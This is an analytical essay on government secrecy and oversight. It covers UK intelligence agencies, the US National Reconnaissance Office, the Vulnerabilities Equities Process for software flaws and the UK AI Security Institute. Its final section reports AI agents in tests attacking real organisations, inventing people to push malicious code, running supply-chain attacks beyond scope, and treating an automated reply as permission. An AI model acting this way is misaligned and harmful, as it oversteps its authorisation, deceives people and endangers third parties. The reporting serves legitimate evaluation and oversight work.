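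Major announced the agencies' total spending for the first time in November 1993. A Treasury paper in 1994 gave their staff numbers for the first time, according to Statewatch's *UK employs 10,766 spies* (1994). MI5 employed 2,235 people, MI6 2,303 and GCHQ 6,228, more than the other two combined. The budget for 1994/95 was £881 million, including the cost of completing new headquarters for MI5 and MI6. The Treasury published these figures "with little fanfare", and an enemy probably could not have done much with them.

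### What the Act protected

The committee could not demand everything it wanted to see. The head of an agency could refuse it "sensitive information", which the UK Parliament defined in Schedule 3 of the Act as:

- information that might identify, or give details of, sources, other assistance or operational methods;
- information about particular operations, whether past, present or planned;
- information from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure.

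The list specifies which subjects are sensitive, but it doesn't require that disclosure would cause harm, and it sets no time limit. An operation still counted as sensitive even if it had ended decades earlier and could no longer endanger anyone. A government could write a similar list for an AI evaluator, replacing operational methods with test questions and foreign intelligence with developers' confidential material. But if it copied the second item unchanged, every test the evaluator had ever run on a particular model would be sensitive, no matter how old the model was.

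The prime minister had a separate power over what the public could read. The committee sent him an annual report, which he had to lay before Parliament. After consulting the committee, he could cut any passage he thought likely to harm the agencies' continuing work if published. Parliament also required him to state whether he had cut anything. Readers would therefore know if something was missing, and MPs could ask him to justify the cut, although they could not check his answer against the missing text.

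### Whether one admission forced the rest

Duff's working party was right that acknowledgement would bring more questions. In December 1988 Hurd complained that people who had been amazed by the MI5 Bill a month before already took it for granted and were pressing for more. After Major's statement, the government published a booklet about MI5 in July 1993 and one about the central intelligence machinery that October, and later released the spending total and the staff numbers. By the end of 1994 it had made some concessions on budgets, control and oversight, the subjects that had worried the working party.

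The longer history fits the prediction less well. Parliament gave MI5 a statute 26 years after Denning printed its directive, and gave GCHQ one 11 years after Thatcher's statement. Most of the disclosures came between 1989 and 1994, when the Cold War was ending and the government faced a court case in Strasbourg and an opposition committed to oversight. Acknowledgement probably made the later steps easier, as it did with the committee, but on this evidence it did not make them unavoidable.

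Despite the questions, the government stayed silent about operations. According to Hansard, Major repeated in July 1994 that ministers would not discuss them in Parliament, and he extended the refusal to matters that the new committee would examine. Thirty years after the Act, MI5 had an Instagram account and its head gave interviews, but neither required it to describe a current investigation.

Some methods also stayed secret for decades even though the laws used to authorise them were public. The government first admitted in February 2015 that its agencies hacked computers. *A Democratic Licence to Operate* traces the legal authority to section 5 of the 1994 Act, the power to interfere with property. For two decades a citizen could read that section without learning that "property" included laptops and mobile phones. MI5 likewise relied on the 1989 Act for an implied power to let its agents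 take part in crimes. A tribunal upheld this by three votes to two, and the government then proposed to make the power explicit in law, as Lewis told MPs in the debate on the *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Bill*. Publishing a mandate protects citizens less if its wording is broad enough to cover practices they would not expect.

Critics doubted from the start that the committee would discover such things. Roche (1993) objected in a parliamentary motion, *Intelligence Services*, that the prime minister would hand-pick the members. The Labour MP John Gilbert, who later joined the committee, pointed out that it had no power to send for people and papers. Another Labour MP, Dale Campbell-Savours, asked why members bound by the Official Secrets Act could not see some operational material, as their American counterparts did. Cunningham wanted a full select committee, which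 would answer to Parliament, but he agreed with Hurd that it should stay out of operations. Attempts to strengthen the committee failed, and the Bill passed its final Commons vote by 216 to 10.

By March 1993 the tribunal had not upheld a single complaint, according to an MP who had read two of the MI5 commissioner's reports (Hansard, 1993). MI5 may have done nothing wrong in those cases, or the tribunal may have been too weak to find out, and he could not tell which from the figure alone.

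The committee's work expanded over the years, but its remit still left gaps. In June 2022 an MP asked whether any such arrangement covered Britain's special forces. Lewis (2022), in *National Security Bill*, answered that none did and that the committee would not offer to take on the job without more resources.

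## The US National Reconnaissance Office, unacknowledged until 1992

In September 1992, four months after John Major acknowledged MI6, the US government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which had managed US spy satellites for 31 years. Until then the government had classified even the name, so officials broke the rules just by mentioning the NRO in public.

### How a partly open programme became secret

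Some of America's early work on spy satellites was done openly. President Eisenhower ordered that the Air Force's satellite project, SAMOS, stay unclassified, although its pictures and operational details were secret. Richelson (2008), in *Out of the Black*, a collection of declassified documents, notes that the Pentagon listed the office responsible for SAMOS in its unclassified telephone directory in April 1961. Meanwhile, the CIA was running a covert satellite project, CORONA. On 6 September 1961, a letter from the deputy defence secretary to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, created the NRO to bring the two efforts together.

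The charter of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) was a series of secret agreements between the Pentagon and the CIA. According to a declassified NRO memo, the first agreement never really operated. The second, in May 1962, created a single director, but two groups that advised the president on intelligence wanted something more definite. A third agreement settled the director's authority in March 1963. According to a CIA memo from that June, the name "NRO" was Secret, and the existence of the National Reconnaissance Program, which the office carried out, was Top Secret.

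The original reason for this secrecy was diplomatic. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and President Kennedy and his advisers feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States publicly admitted flying them. Silence made it easier for those leaders to ignore the satellites without losing face. Secrecy also protected the technology. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, a critic of the NRO, conceded in 1994 that secrecy had kept other countries from easily counting American systems. But the government could have hidden the number and design of its satellites without hiding the office's name.

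In the early 1970s the NRO's director, John McLucas, suggested to Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the office's name be declassified. McLucas later recalled that Helms feared a "slippery slope" from a harmless disclosure to damaging ones. By 1974 William Colby held Helms's old post. The National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974) records him telling colleagues that he strongly wanted to declassify the NRO's existence, though he later opposed disclosing the intelligence budget.

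### An open secret

*The New York Times* mentioned the NRO briefly in January 1971. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed the name by accident, and *The Washington Post* followed with a long article that December. By January 1974 the CIA had counted eight references in the press. The Pentagon's press office then began to confirm to reporters who asked that the NRO existed and that a senior Air Force civilian directed it, but nothing more.

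The press office was still giving this answer in April 1980, when a consultant mentioned it in a paper for the NRO about declassification. Richelson reports that the NRO's deputy director apparently circled the sentence, and that the press office later stopped confirming the agency's existence. This history counts against Helms's argument, because for more than six years officials admitted two facts to anyone who asked, without being forced to admit a third, and then returned to silence. However, they never regarded the replies as formal declassification, and a formal announcement might have attracted more questions.

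President Carter acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States used satellites to take photographs. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2007) indicate that he did so mainly to convince the public that the government could check Soviet compliance with arms-control agreements. Officials working on a plan of Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, wrote in 1979 that the names of the NRO and its programme "fail to meet the test of classification". The Carter administration ended before it could put the plan into effect. In 1991 Turner still had to call the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" in a magazine article, and told readers that the reasons for classifying its real name were "difficult to comprehend".

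Many people in Washington knew about the NRO. John Warner, later the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, had supervised the Navy's part of it as a Pentagon official around 1970. The committee's members discussed the agency in closed sessions and voted on its budget. But Metzenbaum complained that they could not say its name or even its initials in public, although newspapers printed both. By Pozen's measures, the NRO's existence was by then a fairly shallow secret, but its spending was still a deep secret to almost everyone outside the government.

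### The decision to acknowledge it

In April 1992 a panel led by Robert Fuhrman, a former chief operating officer of the aerospace company Lockheed, recommended declassifying the NRO's existence. Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, had commissioned the panel to advise on the agency's future. The Senate committee also favoured acknowledgement, and the NRO's director, Martin Faga, agreed with Turner's officials that the name no longer deserved protection. By then, many more parts of the government used the satellites' output. The administration had also promised more images to civilian scientists. Richelson told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that this made it increasingly awkward to deny the existence of the agency supplying the images.

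Preparations took five months. The NRO's security staff would have preferred the agency to stay secret, and officials asked the State Department how foreign governments might react. They also had to plan for information requests, lawsuits and how to protect a building that reporters could look for. On 2 September Faga put his case to Gates and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. Gates recommended declassification the next day, and the Pentagon announced it on 18 September.

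The announcement was one page long. The table compares its contents, as given in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), with what the government continued to withhold.

| Subject | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The NRO's name and its place in the Defense Department | Most of its history |
| Mission | Developing, buying and operating spacecraft and aircraft that collect intelligence | Its satellites for intercepting signals |
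| Leadership | The director and two deputies, and how the defence secretary and intelligence chief shared control | The heads of its directorates and the names of other staff |
| Organisation | A Pentagon address and a telephone number | Its internal structure and the headquarters it was building in Virginia |
| Money | The name of the programme that funded it | Its budget |

Faga told staff to keep hiding where they worked and to name only their parent organisation, such as the Air Force. NRO managers advised them which entrances to use to avoid the press. Britain had promised a law to define MI6's powers, whereas the Pentagon drafted a bill to exempt the NRO from freedom-of-information requirements on its organisation, functions and intelligence files. The administration never introduced the bill, although the NRO later gained an exemption from having to search its operational files.

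### The headquarters in Virginia

The NRO's staff were split between the Air Force in Los Angeles and the CIA and Navy in the Washington area. The Senate committee wanted them together, and in November 1990 the agency agreed to buy 68 acres at Westfields, near Washington's Dulles airport. Because the NRO did not officially exist, a subsidiary of the defence company Rockwell acted as buyer and the NRO pretended that the offices were for Rockwell. By 1994, two years after the government acknowledged the agency, four towers totalling about a million square feet were going up and the project was still classified.

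That spring two auditors on the committee's staff examined the project. After senators appealed to President Clinton, the administration declassified it on 8 August, and the committee held a public hearing two days later. *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's record of the hearing, contains several cost figures. In November 1992 the NRO had told committee staff that the building would cost $175 per square foot, which came to about $186 million for 1.06 million square feet. In 1994 it gave the auditors a budget of $347 million, but when the project became public its estimate was $310 million. James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, said about $50 million of that was for computers, furniture and other equipment.

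The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, complained that the NRO had supplied only scattered information. The agency had included the building in the "base" of its secret budget, a single amount for continuing operations, instead of listing it as a new project. Metzenbaum said that the NRO had struggled to work out a total for the auditors because it had "never even told themselves how much they were spending". DeConcini and Warner proposed an amendment to cap spending on the building at $310 million, according to the U.S. Senate's *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (1994).

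The NRO argued in its defence that Congress had known all along. Woolsey produced a September 1990 letter to the committee's chairman about plans for 1.3 million square feet, and written answers from spring 1992 that put the cost of the four buildings at slightly more than $450 million, higher than any figure the senators were now protesting. DeConcini replied that an agency should not announce a building of this size in an answer to a written question, but he admitted that the committee should have asked more. Warner admitted that members had known about the project but not its scope or cost.

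*Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), a history published in the NRO's own journal, reports that investigators later found 22 letters about the building from Faga to the congressional committees. The House intelligence committee backed the agency, and committee member Larry Combest called charges of deception "absolutely erroneous" (*House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). Faga himself thought it plausible that senators had looked at separate parts of the budget without realizing what the total was.

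In November 1994 a joint Pentagon and CIA review concluded that the NRO had not intended to mislead Congress and that construction costs were reasonable. But it also found that the NRO had broken the intelligence agencies' budgeting guidelines by not presenting the building as a new initiative, and that nobody independent had checked how much space the agency needed. The building had room for at least 500 more people. The Pentagon and CIA shared control of the NRO and had appointed the reviewers, so the finding that it had not intended to mislead Congress carries less weight than the criticisms, though the House committee had reached the same conclusion.

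### The unspent money

The headquarters dispute led Congress to look harder at the NRO's finances. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that questions about the building had led to the discovery of unspent funds that a Senate aide called a "pot of gold". John Deutch, who had succeeded Woolsey, opened an inquiry and ordered the NRO to restructure its financial management.

Published figures for this money vary widely, and none of the press figures given here is an audited total. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* reported between $1 billion and $1.7 billion, according to the online encyclopedia entry *National Reconnaissance Office* on Fandom. By 1998 a magazine headline that Moreno cites put the figure at $4 billion. The CIA and DoD inspectors general carried out an official inspection, *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996), but the Pentagon was still dealing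 with a public request for a copy in 2017.

Keith Hall, who became acting director in February 1996, attributed the balances to how the agency had been structured. The Air Force, CIA and Navy programmes had each kept separate accounts, so his predecessor had no single system that showed what the NRO held. In April 1996 President Clinton announced measures to reduce the balances and improve financial management across the intelligence agencies, particularly at the NRO. Hall then helped create a single accounting system for the agency.

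### Whether hiding the agency caused these failures

Senators knew that the NRO existed, had urged it to move into one headquarters building and had approved the purchase of land. But because of the way the NRO presented its budget, they did not have the full cost in one place. *Get Smarter* (1994), in the Federation of American Scientists' Secrecy & Government Bulletin, called the headquarters "a textbook example of how unnecessary secrecy blocks responsible oversight", which is too simple an account of what went wrong between the NRO and the Senate.

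Woolsey testified that the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, also had secret budgets but listed new buildings separately. The CIA's entry for an extension in the 1980s included a picture. Jimmie Hill, the NRO's deputy director, said the NRO had not listed its building separately because only projects that increased intelligence capability counted as new initiatives. Woolsey suggested that the agency's former secrecy might be part of the explanation. The NRO put the building in the base again in its request for 1995, after the agency's existence had become public and Congress had told it to provide full details.

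Keeping its existence secret had a clearer effect on how the NRO built its headquarters. Roger Marsh, who managed the project, told the House committee that the government's usual construction procedures required a named tenant, and the NRO could not be named. Congress let the NRO hire contractors directly, so the project avoided the normal checks on size. The joint review suggested that building openly might have led to an independent assessment and a smaller building, or to the use of a military base that was closing. A government that refused to acknowledge its AI evaluator would probably need a front company to rent offices and secure computers, and it could lose similar checks.

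The unspent balances are less closely connected to the secrecy of the NRO's name. Separate accounts could have caused the same confusion in an acknowledged agency, and investigators found the money three years after the Pentagon acknowledged the NRO. The secret budget probably mattered more, because journalists and independent economists could not compare what Congress had granted with what the NRO had spent. Only a few cleared officials and legislators could make that comparison, and they had missed the unspent money for some time.

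Acknowledging the agency made its headquarters harder to keep secret. Deutch, then deputy defence secretary, told senators that refusing to discuss the building was no longer plausible once the agency was public. Senator Bob Kerrey thought the administration could still have kept the building classified for years.

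## The US process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws

When an American agency finds a flaw in software, it can tell the maker, who will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. Secrecy leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that agencies have at stake. The process deals with zero-days, which are flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not patched.

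The VEP is a closer parallel to AI testing than a satellite agency is. A panel of officials makes classified judgments about what someone could do with a private company's product, and the company's customers bear some of the risk. The government at first kept the whole process secret, and later published the rules but not the judgments. Under Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on AI models, the government has also classified one of the rules, the threshold.

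### From hidden policy to published charter

The government wrote the first charter for the process in 2010 and classified even the existence of the process. For the next three years, most agencies did not follow the charter. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the National Security Agency (NSA) was reviewing the flaws it found, but its reviews never reached the National Security Council (NSC), and the other agencies took little part. Because the process was still secret, outsiders could not complain about the lapse.

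The secrecy ended in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in a code library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this. To make the denial more believable, it revealed that the government had a formal process for such flaws that favoured disclosure. It did not mention that agencies had neglected the process until recently. The NSC also said that weekend that the process favoured disclosure, unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need, according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014).

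On 28 April, Daniel (2014) published *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website that listed the questions he asked when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. He also wrote that the government had "re-invigorated" its efforts to carry out existing policy that spring, which suggests that it had not been doing so before.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the policy eight days later and sued on 1 July. In December ODNI (2014) sent it three documents with deletions. The government maintained that the whole policy was classified, but released part of it in 2015, a few weeks before EFF was due to challenge that claim in court. It still withheld large sections, which Threatpost noted included the steps agencies follow when they evaluate a flaw.

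Some of the deletions were hard to defend. EFF showed that two words deleted from the first page already appeared in a White House document that the government had released. EFF also reported that the government had removed every reference to "offensive" use of flaws, claiming that even admitting to such use would damage national security. Yet Daniel's post had openly discussed how badly the country needed the intelligence it could get by exploiting a flaw. In January 2016 the government released a nearly complete text that admitted the offensive use.

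Judge Richard Seeborg upheld the few remaining deletions in March, after reading the whole document in private. The *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016) found that the hidden passages went beyond what officials had already made public. It also found no sign of bad faith in the original deletions. The main dispute was whether earlier official statements had waived the government's right to withhold the text, so the ruling barely addresses whether releasing it would have done harm.

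After a group called the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the NSA's attack tools in 2016, technology experts demanded to know more about how the government handled flaws, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers had since used lost government tools against victims in the United States and abroad. On 15 November 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a revised charter. New America's Open Technology Institute, which had called for years for reform of a "highly secretive process", welcomed the release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

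### How a flaw moves through the process

The review board includes agencies that want to use flaws and agencies that want software makers to fix them. *Zero Day* lists the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State among the board's members. An agency's position can vary from case to case. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, and Daniel (2026) recalled that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker.

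The board considers flaws that agencies or their contractors discover and some that foreign partners share. Each goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say whether disclosing or withholding the flaw would affect their operations.
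4. If they disagree, the agency that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case. If there is still no consensus, the board votes.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so.
6. If the board decides to withhold, it reconsiders the flaw every year until it chooses disclosure or the flaw becomes public or stops working.

The software maker could therefore learn of an undisputed flaw in a little over two weeks. The board can keep a flaw secret for as long as it renews the decision to do so. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting a withheld flaw, the agencies must tell the secretariat, and the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

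The board can also choose a course between disclosure and silence, by warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or alerting the maker by "indirect means", which the 2017 charter does not explain. An agency that loses can apparently appeal, since an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a critic of the process, has complained that nobody publishes the number of appeals. The charter put the NSC in charge of overseeing the process.

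Daniel listed nine questions in 2014. Four concern the danger to the public: how widely important systems use the software, whether leaving the flaw unpatched creates significant risk, how much harm an enemy or criminal could do with it, and whether anyone can fix or contain it. Two ask how likely someone else is to find the flaw and whether the government would notice if they used it. The other three ask how badly the government needs the intelligence it could gain from the flaw, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

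An agency might find one flaw in a router that most American hospitals use and another in an old program that survives mainly in a hostile country's defence ministry. Nearly all the public-risk questions favour disclosing the first. The second endangers few Americans and may be the only way into the ministry's systems. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and Daniel offered "no hard and fast rules" for them. The published 2017 charter gives priority to the public's interest unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. Outsiders cannot see what the board has accepted as overriding.

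The two kinds of flaw exempt from the review are those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and those a foreign government supplies under a memorandum of understanding. A seller will want a non-disclosure agreement if it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

### What the government reports each year

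The original charter called for an annual report on the flaws under review but did not require anyone to send it to Congress or publish it. In December 2019 Congress created its own reporting requirement, which is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The Director of National Intelligence must give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws entered the process, how many the government disclosed, and how many it excluded from review, by category. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows the makers have patched. In March 2022 Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix.

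Wyden released the first unclassified appendix in January 2025. The one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI confirms that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information, so the appendix gives only one of the two figures Congress asked for. Zero Day reported that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018 but had made only this one available.

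The figure of 39 disclosed flaws is hard to interpret without the total number the board considered. The government has said that it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. Disclosing 39 would be a rate of 91 per cent if the board considered 43 flaws that year, but 10 per cent if it considered 390. The intelligence committees receive the total in the classified report. Publishing the total would give a foreign government some idea of how many flaws the United States was adding to its stock, but not which products they were in.

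The board had decided at least once before to keep each of the ten reconsidered flaws secret. The appendix does not say how long it kept them or why it changed its mind. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, inferred that at every earlier review the board must have thought the risk had not grown enough to disclose the flaw. Zero Day also cited a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND of flaws that a private seller had offered to the government. These generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the software's maker removed them by accident. If the ten were similar, Americans may have used faulty software for years while their government knew about the flaws.

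The table shows what outsiders can now find out about the process.

| Subject | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The main agencies on the board | Some small offices named in the 2010 text |
| Criteria | The questions and the preference for disclosure | How the board weighed them in any case |
| Procedure | The steps, deadlines and voting | A few passages of the 2010 text |
| Exemptions | The two kinds described above | How many flaws agencies exclude |
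| Decisions | The number disclosed in fiscal 2023 | The flaws still withheld, how many there are, and how members voted |

### Exemptions and the lack of an outside check

The exemption for purchases is troubling because a seller who insists on a non-disclosure agreement may be offering the same flaw to other buyers. Someone else is therefore more likely to have it, so a board concerned with public safety would particularly want to review it. However, without the exemption, some sellers might refuse to deal with the government. They could still sell to others, and the software's maker would still not learn of the flaw. How much the exemption matters depends on how many flaws it covers, which the public does not know.

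In 2016, civil liberties groups objected that the board consisted entirely of government agencies, with no public representative or outside oversight. The reports to Congress now provide a limited check, but Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified versions do not contain enough information for proper oversight. His aide wanted the public to know how many decisions were unanimous and how often "offensive agencies" outvoted "defensive agencies". The government could publish both numbers without identifying any flaws.

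The process is also still a policy that a president can rewrite. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them. The law requires intelligence agencies to notify the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit for review. That wording does not clearly cover a change in how the board weighs the flaws it receives.

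Moussouris, who once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that the board can estimate risk reliably. She said that Microsoft itself found this hard because other firms build its code into medical devices, banking machines and critical infrastructure without its knowledge. An independent reviewer would have the same trouble, but could ask how sure the board was of its estimates.

In its replies, the government mostly defends its right to keep some flaws secret. Daniel argued that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or expose a worse flaw that hackers are already using. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes a post in which Joyce wrote that the government needs some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He called weighing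 the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government. These are reasonable arguments against disclosing every flaw, but an outside reviewer with a security clearance could accept both and still check the board's decisions.

### Whether publication did any harm

Nobody appears to have shown that publishing the charter damaged American intelligence. The government had predicted that merely admitting it used flaws offensively would cause damage. It admitted this in January 2016 and voluntarily published a fuller account less than two years later, which it probably would not have done if the first release had gone badly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because officials might keep quiet about an operation they had lost. The Shadow Brokers leak did far more visible damage, but it exposed the attack tools themselves. An AI evaluator's test content is closer to those tools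 than to the charter.

The charter is a weaker guide to whether to publish an AI threshold. An AI developer could exploit a known threshold, while a software maker that knows the board's criteria can do little with them except look for its own flaws. The charter also lists questions for officials to weigh rather than setting a score that could be published.

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that the process must change to handle a coming flood of flaws found with AI. For each flaw, the current rules call for a separate notice to every agency, a response within five days and sometimes a vote. The process led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023.

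## The UK AI Security Institute: a named body with confidential tests

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British government's AI evaluator, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, so the government never had to decide whether to acknowledge it. Critics worried that the institute would slow innovation or duplicate tests that technology companies already ran, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. AISI now regularly publishes results on named models, but it keeps many of its tests and some of its research aims confidential.

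### Mandate, leaders and money

Unlike MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, AISI has no statute of its own. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers can change its tasks without a vote. Its mandate is public all the same. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which came out in May 2025, lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse;
- criminal misuse;
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that could help to make either medicines or weapons;
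- AI systems that act without proper human oversight;
- AI that manipulates or deceives people;
- the wider effects of AI on the economy and society.

AISI says the list may change, and it doesn't bind the institute as a statute would.

AISI has named its leaders from early on. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the chair introduced the research directors, chief technology officer Jade Leung, and an advisory board that included AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's appointment as vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November that year, the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

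Its budget is less clear. In 2024 AISI had about £100 million to last until 2030. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. The two figures are difficult to reconcile unless AISI's funding has grown substantially. The latest Budget provided another £500 million, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but that sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing. The announcement did not give AISI's share.

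### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name fitted what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, he added.

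The change was smaller than the speech made it sound. AISI had tested models for cyber, chemical and biological risks since its first technical post in May 2024, and the head of GCHQ was already on its advisory board. It also continued to work on social questions afterwards. AISI lists among its later work a study of how people use chatbots for political information, another on how AI persuades people, and a benchmark for whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

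A sharper objection to the move towards security is that it reduced the influence of outsiders such as academics and civil society groups. AISI's research agenda gives this some support. It lists three main ways for AISI to have an effect: informing governments, shaping international standards and advising AI companies. When AISI shares findings with policymakers, it concentrates on the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners. AISI did say it published the agenda partly to find collaborators, and in February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million programme of outside research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. However, grants do more to give AISI influence over researchers than the reverse. The objection is plausible, but establishing it would require evidence of how much AISI listened to outsiders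 before 2025.

### What AISI publishes

AISI published about 40 posts between February and October 2026, some of them to release software. Its best-known tool, Inspect, dates from 2024 and lets anyone run evaluations of a language model and score the answers. A university group can use Inspect with its own questions to examine AISI's general method without seeing the institute's confidential ones.

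AISI combined two years of test results in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. In those tests, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

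DSIT said the Trends Report would become a regular publication. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 contains no second edition, though shorter posts have updated some of the figures. The Trends Report estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up.

AISI left the models' names out of an early set of results, but by 2026 it was publishing detailed evaluations of named models. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next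 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also sets out the test's limits. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expected a larger allowance to improve the results. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The April result also soon understated what the model could do. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten.

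AISI has also published an account of a serious failure of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system. AISI had given the AI agents under test open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

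AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It also informed GitHub, where the agents had been active, and contacted other people affected. An unacknowledged evaluator could hardly have warned the people its tests had put at risk without revealing itself.

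Two months later AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar attacks in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. The model often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. The main doubt about the result is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

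AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch but published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Testing before launch lets a developer fix problems before customers get the model, but customers may have to decide whether to use it before they can read AISI's findings.

### What AISI withholds

In its research agenda, AISI wrote that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because of the sensitivity of its work. Hiding methods can protect test questions, but hiding research objectives goes further because it prevents the public from knowing everything AISI is trying to find out. Readers can tell that the published agenda is incomplete, but not whether it omits one minor project or an entire programme.

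AISI listed dual-use science among its six areas but stated in a note that it would give no details of that work, which makes the work a shallow secret of the simplest kind. For criminal misuse, AISI described how it wrote a large set of questions with other government bodies, used a language model to grade the answers, and recorded whether the tested model gave substantial help, gave little help or refused. It printed one sample question, about embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. Readers can tell from this what kind of test AISI runs, but developers get very little they could use to train a model.

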